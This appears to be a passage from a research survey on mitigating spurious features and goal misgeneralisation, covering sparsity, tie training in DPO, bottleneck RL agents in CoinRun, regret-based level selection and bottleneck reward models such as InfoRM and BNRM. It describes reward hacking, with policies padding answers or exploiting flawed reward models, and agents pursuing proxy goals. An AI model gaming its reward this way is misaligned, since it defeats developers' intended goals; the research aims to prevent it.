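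Training on several tasks can favour the separate code if each task uses only a few features. Suppose one task is to name the animal, which depends on s, and another is to name the terrain, which depends on b. The tasks share an encoder, but each has its own linear predictor, with a penalty on the number of non-zero weights. The separate code needs two non-zero weights in total, while the mixed code needs four. Only codes that reorder or rescale s and b can reach the minimum of two, so sparsity identifies the underlying factors up to order and scale.

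The tasks have to be varied enough. If one task depends on shape, s, and the other on shape plus background, s + b, a code that stores s and b separately needs three weights, but a code that stores s and s + b needs only two. The penalty then favours a coordinate that mixes shape with background.

A similar argument applies to a model that reconstructs its inputs, if each observed variable depends on only a few latent factors. A sparse decoder gives every observed variable its own set of weights on the factors. A spike-and-slab lasso prior encourages most of those weights to be close to zero. For a weight w, the prior is

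(1 − ω) (a₀/2) e^(−a₀|w|) + ω (a₁/2) e^(−a₁|w|),

where ω is the probability of the slab and a₀ is much larger than a₁. It has the same form as George and McCulloch's prior, but with Laplace distributions in place of normal ones.

Suppose two observed variables depend only on s and two others depend only on b. The separate code then needs four non-zero decoder weights, and the evenly mixed code needs eight. Again, only reordered or rescaled versions of s and b need as few as four. The argument needs such variables, which may be hard to find among the pixels of photographs where animals appear in different positions.

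The sparsity in SparC-IB does not guarantee this by itself, because it applies only to the number of coordinates each input uses. Suppose every photograph uses two coordinates with equal noise. Replacing s and b with (s + b)/√2 and (s − b)/√2 changes neither the number of coordinates nor the Gaussian penalty. If the decoder adjusts to match, the objective has the same value for both codes.

Per-input sparsity could favour separate coordinates for shape and background if some inputs used only shape and others only background, but SparC-IB's fixed order of coordinates rules that out.

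Identifying the factors also doesn't show which of them is spurious. A model trained to name both animals and terrain might store shape and background separately, but either one would still predict "cow" in the original data. Someone would have to choose between them or use other information, such as data from a new environment.

### Pairs of answers that should tie

Tie training adds examples in which differences in spurious features should not affect the outcome. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) developed it for language models that learn from human preferences. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example pairs an answer people preferred with one they rejected. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Each answer's score is based on how much training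 has changed its probability.

Moya and colleagues assume that each score is a weighted sum of core features, such as quality, and spurious features, such as length. They show that training will generally give spurious features some weight, even with unlimited data, if preferred answers are longer on average or if differences in length are correlated with differences in quality. With one feature of each kind and small values of m, the spurious weight is proportional to

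v d_s − r d_c,

where d_c and d_s are the average core and spurious differences between preferred and rejected answers, v is the average squared core difference, and r is the average product of the two differences.

The weight is zero if length's correlation with quality fully accounts for the average difference in length, so that d_s = (r/v) d_c. This happens if people's choices depend only on quality and follow the same logistic model that DPO uses. The spurious feature then adds no information once the core feature is known, as with a bottleneck. The theorem is more worrying when length helps predict people's choices beyond what quality explains, or when the logistic model doesn't fit.

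To reduce the weight on spurious features, Moya and colleagues add pairs of equally good answers and randomly label one answer in each pair as preferred. If the two scores differ by m, the average loss for a pair is ½ ln(1 + e^(−m)) + ½ ln(1 + e^m), which is 0.69 when m = 0, 0.81 when m = 1 and 1.13 when m = 2. Training therefore brings the scores closer together. It can do this only by changing the weights on the spurious features, because the core features are the same for both answers. But a bottleneck penalises information about core and spurious features alike.

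A companion post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, describes an experiment in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, had to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined the right answer, but in training, details such as the street number and lobby size had a correlation of 0.99 with the right answer. The researchers removed or reversed that correlation in two of the three tests. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

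| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With 30% ties that differed little in spurious features | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With 30% ties that differed greatly in spurious features | 92 | 83 | 87 |

The ties improved accuracy under both shifts while barely reducing ordinary accuracy. The kind of tie also mattered, which suggests that the gain didn't come simply from more data. In the last row, accuracy was higher with the correlation reversed than with it removed. A model that ignored the spurious features completely would probably score about the same in both cases, so this one may have learned a slight preference in the opposite direction.

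In a separate neural network experiment, accuracy under the reversed correlation stayed at about 25% as the number of ordinary pairs rose from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 examples.

Some ties are much more useful than others. A tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same score. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) therefore chose the ties whose two answers differed most in score under a model trained on ordinary preferences. With 500 ties and a reversed correlation, this raised accuracy on a hotel task to 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for randomly chosen ties. In a second task, where the model had to prefer safe answers regardless of how many emojis they contained, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 68.4%. A tie can also do harm, because reducing one spurious weight affects how training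 adjusts the others.

In both tasks, the researchers created the ties by changing features they already knew were spurious. The companion post argues that this isn't always necessary, because varied, equally good answers should differ in many spurious features that nobody has identified. This would be an important advantage over methods that need a list of shortcuts, but the hotel and emoji experiments don't test it. Moya, Matlia and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties from natural data.

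*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels each tie against the unwanted style instead of at random, and weights these pairs so that the average style difference across all the data is zero at the start of training. This requires the developer to know which style the original data favour.

Ties can also reduce ordinary performance. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding ties to the training data for standard DPO made models worse at translation and summarisation. Two modified versions of DPO that assign a probability to a tie avoided this decline.

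The method also depends on someone who can recognise equal quality. A commenter on the companion post imagines training labels from quick judgements that correlate at 0.8 with real quality, while careful judgements correlate at 0.95. Pairs that tie under careful judgement could make the model rely less on whatever fools a quick judge. The reply agrees that these pairs could not correct errors that the careful judge also makes.

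## Bottlenecks in reinforcement learning and the goals agents learn

The fourth premise is that an agent without the spurious feature will pursue the intended goal after a distribution shift. Testing this requires an environment where the intended goal and a proxy goal lead to the same behaviour in training but to different behaviour after the shift. CoinRun with a moved coin is such an environment, and researchers have trained several bottleneck agents on CoinRun. But a targeted literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that tested an agent with an information bottleneck after moving the coin.

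### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agent's input was the screen's pixels. It received a reward of 10 for touching the coin, which ended the level. For the tests, they moved the coin from the right-hand wall to a random spot that the agent could reach.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the researchers also calculated how often such an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their trained agent missed the coin less often than this baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a different baseline, a blind policy that only moved or jumped to the right. On 50,000 levels with the coin moved, the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% and the blind policy in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the 3.63-point difference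 may come from the trained agent avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it to the end of the level much less often, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues instead spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent then collected coins anywhere in a level. But a little variety isn't always enough. In a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the upper right corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

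The CoinRun agent had learned two stand-ins. Its network has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, so removing one stand-in could leave the other.

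In another game, Keys and Chests, the agent is rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the tests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. The agent overvalued keys, but a bottleneck can't fix this by discarding information about them, because the agent needs keys to open chests.

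### Failures of goal and failures of capability

Langosco and colleagues classify a low-scoring agent by asking which of two kinds of process better explains its path τ, the sequence of states and actions. An "agent" in their formal sense pursues some reward function R, while a "device" follows some fixed rule d without necessarily pursuing anything. They average over many possibilities of each kind:

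p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) η(d),

where η gives the prior probability of each reward function or rule. If reward is low but p_agt is higher than p_dev on average, the failure is one of goal.

They checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths generated by rule rather than by trained agents. One set of paths went efficiently to the goal's former location. Their negative log-probability, where lower means a better fit, was 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture. For another set, which mostly wandered at random, the values were 72 and 69. The definition therefore classified only the first set as goal-directed. The definition is hard to apply to large environments because the sums become intractable and nobody knows the right prior over goals.

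*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a readable decision tree. The agent trained in a grid world where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the policy suited only this layout, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The work presents this as goal misgeneralisation, but an agent that gets stuck isn't competently pursuing another goal. The tree helped detect the problem, but correcting it would still require more varied training or another remedy.

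### Does removing the feature correct the goal?

Some researchers think that goal misgeneralisation results directly from causal confusion, in which a learner mistakes something that accompanies a cause for the cause itself. In CoinRun, the coin causes the reward and the end of the level merely accompanies the coin, but the agent learns to pursue the end of the level if that is easier to learn. On this view, an agent that no longer relies on the spurious feature should no longer pursue the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues similarly suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might help a model find the true cause of its reward.

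An experiment with the video game Pong provides some support for using bottlenecks to correct goal misgeneralisation. The built-in opponent constantly follows the ball, so its paddle indicates where the ball is. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that an ordinary agent scored well in the normal game but failed to catch the ball when they hid the opponent. Their own agent uses a concept bottleneck, which represents the game with quantities people can understand, such as the positions of objects and the distances between them. An expert corrected the problem by removing the misleading information about the opponent's paddle, so that the agent had to rely on the ball.

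This is the closest test of premise 4 for any kind of bottleneck, but a concept bottleneck does not penalise bits. The expert had to know which concept was misleading, and the researchers gave the agent the objects' properties instead of making it find them in the pixels. Delfosse and colleagues call the original agent's problem goal misalignment, but an agent that can't catch the ball without a cue may lack a skill rather than have a wrong goal.

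Ngo and colleagues give a reason to doubt that better generalisation leads to better goals. They consider an agent that plans with a learned transition model, which predicts the outcomes of actions, and a learned reward model, which scores those outcomes. Improving the transition model should make the agent more competent in new settings, but if the reward model is systematically biased, the agent will plan more competently towards the wrong goal. They conclude that methods which usually improve generalisation may be "ineffective or harmful" when the goal is wrong.

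Suppose an agent heads for the right-hand end of every CoinRun level, dies on the way in 30 levels out of 100, and touches the moved coin by accident in 60% of the remaining 70. It collects the coin in 42 levels and passes it by in 28. If a bottleneck reduces the deaths to 10 without changing where the agent is heading, the agent collects the coin in 54 levels and passes it by in 36. The return rises, but the agent also competently pursues the wrong goal in more levels. To detect a change of goal, researchers would have to count deaths separately and compare the agent with an equally skilful one that ignores the coin.

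The two views are compatible if they apply to different parts of the agent. Removing the opponent's paddle changed the information that the Pong agent used to choose its target. A bottleneck that discards wall textures might help a CoinRun agent recognise obstacles without changing its target.

### Putting a bottleneck in an agent

Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, put a VIB layer inside an actor-critic network. An encoder turns the state s (the current screen) into a noisy code z, and both the actor and the critic receive only z. The loss is

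L_actor + λ_V L_critic − λ_H H + β D_KL[p(z|s) ‖ r(z)],

where H rewards varied actions and the last term is the usual VIB penalty. L_actor raises the probability of each action in proportion to its advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. Actions therefore take the place of the label Y, and the information that counts as relevant is whatever helps to choose the actions that paid off in training.

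Noise causes problems in reinforcement learning that it doesn't cause in classification, because the agent's actions determine what data it sees. A badly timed random code can make the character walk into an enemy and end the level early. Noise in the critic also makes the actor's updates less reliable. Selective noise injection therefore uses the mean code both when the agent plays and in the critic. The actor's update combines a gradient calculated with noise and one calculated without it.

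Igl and colleagues first tested VIB on a synthetic classification task with five classes. Each training example contained two patterns that identified its class, but only one kind also appeared in the test data. Networks trained with VIB relied more on that kind than networks trained with the other regularisation methods did, especially when there were few examples. An ideal bottleneck would not have favoured either pattern, since each was enough to identify the class in training, so the advantage probably came from the way the network learned. In some tests, the misleading patterns also came in more varieties, which made the reliable pattern easier to learn. In CoinRun, by contrast, the proxy goal appears to be easier to learn than the real one.

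In CoinRun itself, agents trained on 500 levels and were tested on new levels of the highest difficulty. An agent with the bottleneck, selective noise, weight decay and data augmentation scored significantly higher than one without the bottleneck and noise. Without weight decay and augmentation, the bottleneck sped up learning, but the agent eventually overfitted.

These results concern only return on new levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, puts the coin at the far right of every level, and Igl and colleagues followed its set-up. An agent that skilfully ran to the right could therefore get a perfect score without recognising coins. Igl and colleagues acknowledge that compression doesn't guarantee robustness when the data distribution shifts, but they expect it to help in most environments because these rely on consistent mechanisms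 such as physical laws. That is a reason to expect better capabilities, but not to expect the agent to learn the intended goal, since physical laws don't determine which object the designers wanted it to reach.

### Changed dynamics and changed backgrounds

In *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020) maximised expected return while limiting how much information the code keeps about the state. A strong penalty early in training can prevent an agent from learning anything useful, so they began without compression and gradually increased the penalty weight β, a procedure called annealing.

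In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. Lu and colleagues trained agents with pole lengths from 0.45 to 0.55 and tested them with lengths from 0.1 to 1.7 and a wider range of push forces. The ordinary agent failed at unfamiliar pole lengths, but the bottleneck agent succeeded in almost all the test settings. The number of successful settings rose as β increased from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, then fell sharply as β increased further. A simulated two-legged robot with a bottleneck also did better than one without at most unfamiliar body densities, especially low ones.

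Each of these tasks had the same goal throughout, such as balancing the pole or moving forward. Lu and colleagues also tested agents in new mazes, where a tight bottleneck roughly halved the time needed to reach near-optimal reward. But the agents trained on the reward in each new maze, so the result measures how quickly they relearned rather than which goal they carried over.

*DRIBO* (Fan and Li, 2022) defines irrelevant information differently, as anything visible in only one of two randomly altered versions of the same sequence of screens. The two versions might be cropped differently, for example. The method encodes each version, favours information that the two codes share, and penalises differences between them. A coin and a wall that appear in both versions therefore both count as relevant, whichever one earns the reward.

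DRIBO worked well when the distraction was irrelevant. In simulated robot tasks with unfamiliar videos playing in the background, its average return was 25% higher than that of the next best method. On new CoinRun levels, with the coin again in its usual place, its return was 9.2, compared with 8.5 for the same kind of agent without DRIBO. The only reward is 10 for collecting the coin, so the agents collected it in about 92% and 85% of levels. IDAAC, which has no information bottleneck, scored 9.4.

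| Study | Tasks | What changed in the tests | Did the intended goal and a stand-in come apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igl and colleagues | CoinRun | Level layout | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Mazes, CartPole, simulated robots | Layout or physical properties | No |
| Fan and Li | Simulated robots, 16 video games | Background or level layout | No |

### What compression would do to the coin

The objective that Igl and colleagues used gives some indication of what would happen if someone moved the coin. In ordinary CoinRun training, the best action almost never depends on where the coin is, because the agent should keep moving right and avoid obstacles. The actor therefore doesn't need the coin's position, and a bottleneck would save bits by discarding it. The critic benefits from knowing how near the end of the level is, but it can judge this from the wall as well as from the coin. When two features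 are perfectly correlated like this, compression does not favour the right one. An agent with a strong bottleneck might even lose the ability to notice a coin in a new place.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related lemma about two goals that have the same optimal policies throughout training but very different ones in some new situation. If training can produce any capable agent that is optimal on the training data, it can produce one that pursues the wrong goal. Compression may narrow the range of agents that training produces, but it helps only if it excludes those with the wrong goal. In CoinRun, compression could instead favour agents with the goal "go right".

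An agent can also create a misleading correlation through its own behaviour. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding and illustrate it with a maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal indicating which of two goals to reach. Once it has learned a separate path for each colour, it can infer the colour from its location, so it no longer needs to remember the signal to reach the right goal every time.

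Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze and then added ice that made them slip from one path to the other. The agents could no longer choose the correct goal, and their average return fell. During training, location had correlated with the correct goal only because the agents kept taking the same routes. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, contrasts this with earlier work on imitation learning, where the agent doesn't contribute to the spurious correlation.

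They measure a representation's size in variables rather than bits, and by that measure the smallest one that suits the agent's usual routes leaves out the signal. On those routes the location already determines the signal, so adding the signal to the code adds no information, and an ideal bottleneck would favour neither keeping it nor dropping it. That is not enough here, because the agent needs the signal as soon as it slips.

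### Changing the training levels

Another approach doesn't constrain the agent's latent code, but trains the agent more often on levels where pursuing the wrong goal earns a low return. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call these "distinguishing levels" in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Their method uses regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets.

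Suppose the cheese is in the corner of the maze in 99% of training levels, and a mouse that always goes to the corner earns 1 on those levels and 0 on the rest. Its average return is 0.99, only 0.01 below the best possible, so ordinary training may stop improving it. But its regret is 1 on any level where the cheese is elsewhere, and an adversary that chose levels to maximise regret would choose those levels.

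Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of training. Returns lie between 0 and 1 in the first, and ε is how far from optimal the trained policy may be:

- **Maximum expected value.** If the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε, a policy can be within ε of optimal in training and still pursue the stand-in perfectly in deployment. Its return there falls short of the best possible by more than bC, where b is the share of distinguishing levels in deployment and C measures how badly the stand-in can do on them.
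- **Minimax expected regret.** Any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels.

The second theorem holds because the policy can observe the whole level, so an ideal policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of the ideal has regret of at most ε on each level, and so on any mixture of levels. With b = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the first theorem allows a shortfall of more than 0.45 however small ε is, as long as the proportion of distinguishing levels is no larger than ε.

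The researchers tested this in three grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner. In another, it was usually on a dish, which was the stand-in. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. In the corner and key tasks, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, though 1% was enough to prevent this in the dish task.

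The regret-based methods estimate which levels have high regret and replay them. ACCEL, one of these methods, also makes small random edits to these levels. When given the exact best return for each level, ACCEL was robust in all three tasks even when only 0.001% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. In the corner task, when 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing, every regret-based method succeeded and ordinary training failed.

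The methods did worse when they had to estimate regret from experience. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. High scores on distinguishing levels were hard to achieve by chance, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done. The theorem assumes an ideal adversary, which current methods do not always approximate closely.

This approach also needs access to distinguishing levels and a correct reward on them, although developers don't have to know what the stand-in is. If the starting levels include no distinguishing ones, ACCEL can still succeed when its edits create some, but a bottleneck can't add the missing evidence.

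Changing the levels would also change what a bottleneck keeps. Suppose an agent chooses between two moves, and the cheese and the corner call for different moves in 1% of cases. Once the code contains the corner's direction, knowing the cheese's direction adds only 0.08 bits about the right move. If the adversary raises the share of conflicts to 50%, knowing the cheese's direction adds a full bit. Compression and regret-based training might therefore work well together, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test a bottleneck.

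Armstrong and colleagues added evidence in CoinRun in another way. Their proprietary method, ACE, explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward, then produced two possible reward functions. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures, which supplied one bit of information. After further training on the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of new levels. A version that maximised the average of the two functions without human input reached 65.42%. The ACE agent had extra practice on levels with moved coins, so some of the gain could come from skill. But it also went back for a coin in a level where the standard agent stayed stuck at the wall, which is better evidence that its goal had changed.

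### Goals that persist from earlier training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how an agent's training history affects its goals. Agents trained to find coloured shapes in mazes, sometimes with a different target in a second stage, then chose between pairs of objects. Their choices were fairly consistent, in that a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

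Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a maze where they had trained an agent to reach a yellow line. Given a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Developers therefore can't assume that agents will always learn the same kind of feature in place of the intended goal.

Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second target didn't have. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent that has already learned to run right might also keep that goal when a bottleneck is added later. Lu and colleagues' annealing procedure could be vulnerable to this, because it lets an agent learn a successful policy before compression becomes strong.

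## Bottlenecks in reward models for language models

The agents in CoinRun and the maze games got their reward from the game, so the reward was correct. A language model that learns from human feedback gets its reward from another neural network, the reward model, which can also pick up spurious features. Several research groups have put a bottleneck or a sparse code inside the reward model to prevent this.

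### How a reward model learns from pairs of answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, the language model (now called the policy) writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

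The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score, s. The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Training minimises the same loss as DPO, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is now the preferred answer's lead in this score. The loss is 0.69 nats when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the preferred answer leads by 1, and 0.13 when it leads by 2.

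Only the difference between two scores for the same prompt affects this loss. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a maths question leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine whether a good proof should score higher than a good poem.

Answer length becomes a spurious feature because it often accompanies quality. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that annotators are told to choose the more informative answer, and more detailed answers tend to be longer. If annotators choose the longer answer in 70% of the training pairs, length carries 0.12 bits of information about their choice, and a reward model that measured only length would predict that choice better than chance.

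The association stops holding during the last stage of RLHF, because the policy controls the length of its answers. If the reward model adds 0.2 points for every hundred words, a thousand words of padding add 2 points. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that people would choose the padded answer over an otherwise identical one 88% of the time.

### A wrong reward or a wrong goal

In this example, the reward model has generalised wrongly, and the policy learns to pad its answers because padding earns reward. *InfoRM* calls the reward model's error "reward misgeneralisation" and traces reward hacking, the policy's exploitation of a faulty reward, to it.

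Goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense occurs under a correct reward. Suppose a perfect reward model scores the policy's answers, but every training prompt calls for a long explanation. The policy could learn to write at length whatever the question and get full reward. It would then pad its answer when a user asked for a date. Improving the reward model would not prevent this, because the reward was already correct.

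Some authors treat reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation as the same failure. Li and colleagues cite Langosco and colleagues in their account of reward hacking, although the reward in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment was correct. Bottleneck methods for reward models address wrong rewards. Tests of these methods can show whether compression removes a spurious feature (premise 2), but a better reward doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn the intended goal (premise 4).

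### InfoRM

InfoRM encodes each answer, together with its prompt, as a noisy Gaussian code Z, and a small network computes the score from Z. In the extended version, Miao and colleagues write the objective as

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z|Y),

where X is the input and Y records which answer people preferred. The second term is the one that Fischer penalised, I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), so the objective has the same solutions as an ordinary bottleneck with a compression weight of β/(1 + β). For training, they use the VIB bound, which gives the Bradley-Terry loss plus β times the divergence of each answer's code from a standard Gaussian.

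The code can drop names, topics and anything else that doesn't help to predict people's choices. It can also drop length without making the predictions less accurate if quality fully explains those choices, but not if people favour the longer of two equally good answers.

Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM with four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The other experiments on bottlenecks in reward models that state a size used models no larger than 8 billion parameters. On new preference pairs from the two training data sets, InfoRM's accuracy was within half a point of an ordinary reward model's in seven of eight comparisons. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs from other sources, InfoRM was 1.2 to 3.8 points more accurate.

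The gain was only 0.4 to 1.2 points on RM-Bench, which is designed to separate content from style and is therefore the more relevant test of whether a reward model has stopped relying on length and formatting. The RewardBench results show better generalisation, but that could also come from less overfitting.

### A penalty on unusual codes

InfoRM did not stop reward hacking completely. When the policies trained on prompts about harmful requests, their answers improved at first and then got somewhat worse. In 2025, Miao and colleagues added a second safeguard, called IBL, which uses the codes of answers that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning. With μ as the mean of those codes and Σ as their covariance matrix, the policy maximises

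s − γ √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where s is the answer's score, z is its code and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a code is relative to the normal variation in each direction. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Moving 0.5 along the first adds a distance of 0.5, but moving 0.5 along the second adds a distance of 5.

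They chose this penalty because answers that exploited the reward model had unusual codes. GPT-4 identified such answers from a list of typical signs, including excessive caution, irrelevant replies and repetitive text. For all four language models, the codes of these answers were much further from μ than those of normal answers. In an ordinary reward model's latent space, outliers were a less reliable sign of reward hacking.

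The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy's probability for each word close to the original model's. The table compares InfoRM with an ordinary reward model used with this penalty. The first number is the percentage of prompts from a harmlessness data set on which GPT-4 judged InfoRM's policy better, and the second is the percentage on which GPT-4 judged it worse. The rest were ties.

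| Language model | InfoRM alone | InfoRM with the latent penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.9 / 28.4 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.6 / 32.9 | 45.2 / 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.7 / 37.8 | 33.9 / 27.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.1 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 18.8 |

InfoRM beat the ordinary safeguard on all four models when it included the latent penalty, but lost on two of them without it. On prompts asking for help, InfoRM won clearly even without the penalty. For example, the Llama 2 policy won 64.4% of those comparisons and lost 9.9%.

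The latent penalty doesn't correct the reward. If the code still encodes length and the reward model overrates long answers, the penalty outweighs the extra reward for extreme length but may not outweigh it for moderate padding. The penalty can also discourage a good answer that is unlike anything the original model would have written. Its advantage over the KL penalty is that the policy can change its wording freely as long as the code stays within the normal range.

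### A planted phrase

Li and colleagues tested InfoRM on a spurious feature whose relation to the labels they controlled. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one answer in some of the training pairs. The preferred answer got the phrase in 70% of these pairs in one version of the training data and 30% in another. In the test, they always added it to the rejected answer. The table gives percentage accuracy when 80% of the training data contained the phrase.

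| Where the phrase usually appeared in training | Test pairs | Ordinary reward model | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | Unchanged | 86.4 | 86.4 | 87.2 |
| Preferred answer | Phrase on rejected answer | 79.7 | 84.0 | 86.2 |
| Rejected answer | Unchanged | 82.3 | 89.5 | 88.0 |
| Rejected answer | Phrase on rejected answer | 90.7 | 91.9 | 92.2 |

When the phrase had usually marked the preferred answer, adding it to rejected answers lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 6.7 points and InfoRM's by 2.4. When it had usually marked the rejected answer, the same change raised the ordinary model's accuracy by 8.4 points and InfoRM's by 2.4. InfoRM therefore relied on the phrase less than the ordinary model did in both cases, but it didn't ignore it.

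This is some of the most direct evidence for premise 2 in language models, but the shortcut was weak. Even when the phrase appeared in 80% of the pairs, it carried only about 0.1 bits about each choice, so a moderate compression penalty could outweigh its value. A phrase that marked the preferred answer 95% of the time would carry about 0.7 bits wherever it appeared, and a bottleneck would be much more likely to keep it.

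DIR, Li and colleagues' own method, rewards predictive information as usual but penalises only information about an attribute the developer names, such as which answer is longer. A second network is trained to predict the attribute from the reward model's internal representation, and the reward model is trained to make that prediction harder. Li and colleagues argue that a general bottleneck such as InfoRM can't guarantee the removal of a bias, because its objective doesn't refer to that bias. Like tie training, DIR uses outside information about what should not affect the score.

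### BNRM: sparse factors for each answer

The closest counterpart of SparC-IB for language models is the Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM), which Duan and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It calculates the score of an answer as

s = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K,

with K = 1,024 in the published algorithm. Each θ measures how strongly a latent factor is active in this particular answer, and each Φ is that factor's weight, which is the same for all answers. None of these numbers can be negative, so a factor can raise the score or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. The model penalises a bad answer only by giving it fewer or weaker valuable factors than its rival.

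A language model reads the prompt and the answer and outputs two numbers for each factor, a shape k and a scale λ. These define a Weibull distribution, which covers only positive values. The model draws the activation as

θ = λ (−ln(1 − u))^(1/k),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. As in VIB, the randomness comes from outside the network, so gradients can pass through k and λ. The weights Φ have Weibull distributions of their own. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus a small multiple (usually 10⁻⁵) of the divergence of both sets of distributions from Gamma priors.

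The Gamma(1, 1) prior in Duan and colleagues' algorithm does little to switch factors off, although they say that the Gamma priors enforce sparsity. This prior is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. If a factor's activation is also exponentially distributed, with mean a, its divergence from the prior is a − 1 − ln a nats. This is zero when a = 1 and 3.6 when a = 0.01, so the penalty pulls the average activation towards 1 rather than 0. The inactive factors more likely come from the encoder's ReLU, which sets negative values of the scale to zero. Duan and colleagues also note that the ReLU encourages sparsity.

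SparC-IB, by contrast, removes a coordinate's Gaussian penalty when it switches that coordinate off. But BNRM has no fixed order of factors, so it could use a factor that encoded accuracy without also using one that encoded length.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* instead adds a separately pretrained sparse autoencoder to a reward model, mainly to make the model's scores easier to explain.

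### Did BNRM stop rewarding length?

Duan and colleagues found that score correlated less with answer length in BNRM (0.123) than in an ordinary reward model (0.488) on the hard subset of RM-Bench, where the worse answer in each pair is longer and better formatted. BNRM achieved this without any labels for length. Both models used Gemma 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and 40,000 training pairs.

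But BNRM still chose the wrong answer in most of the hard pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 50%. In the easy subset, the better answer also has the more elaborate style, and in the normal subset both answers have the same style.

| Reward model | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.6 | 61.7 | 76.4 |
| BNRM | 36.3 | 62.1 | 82.9 |

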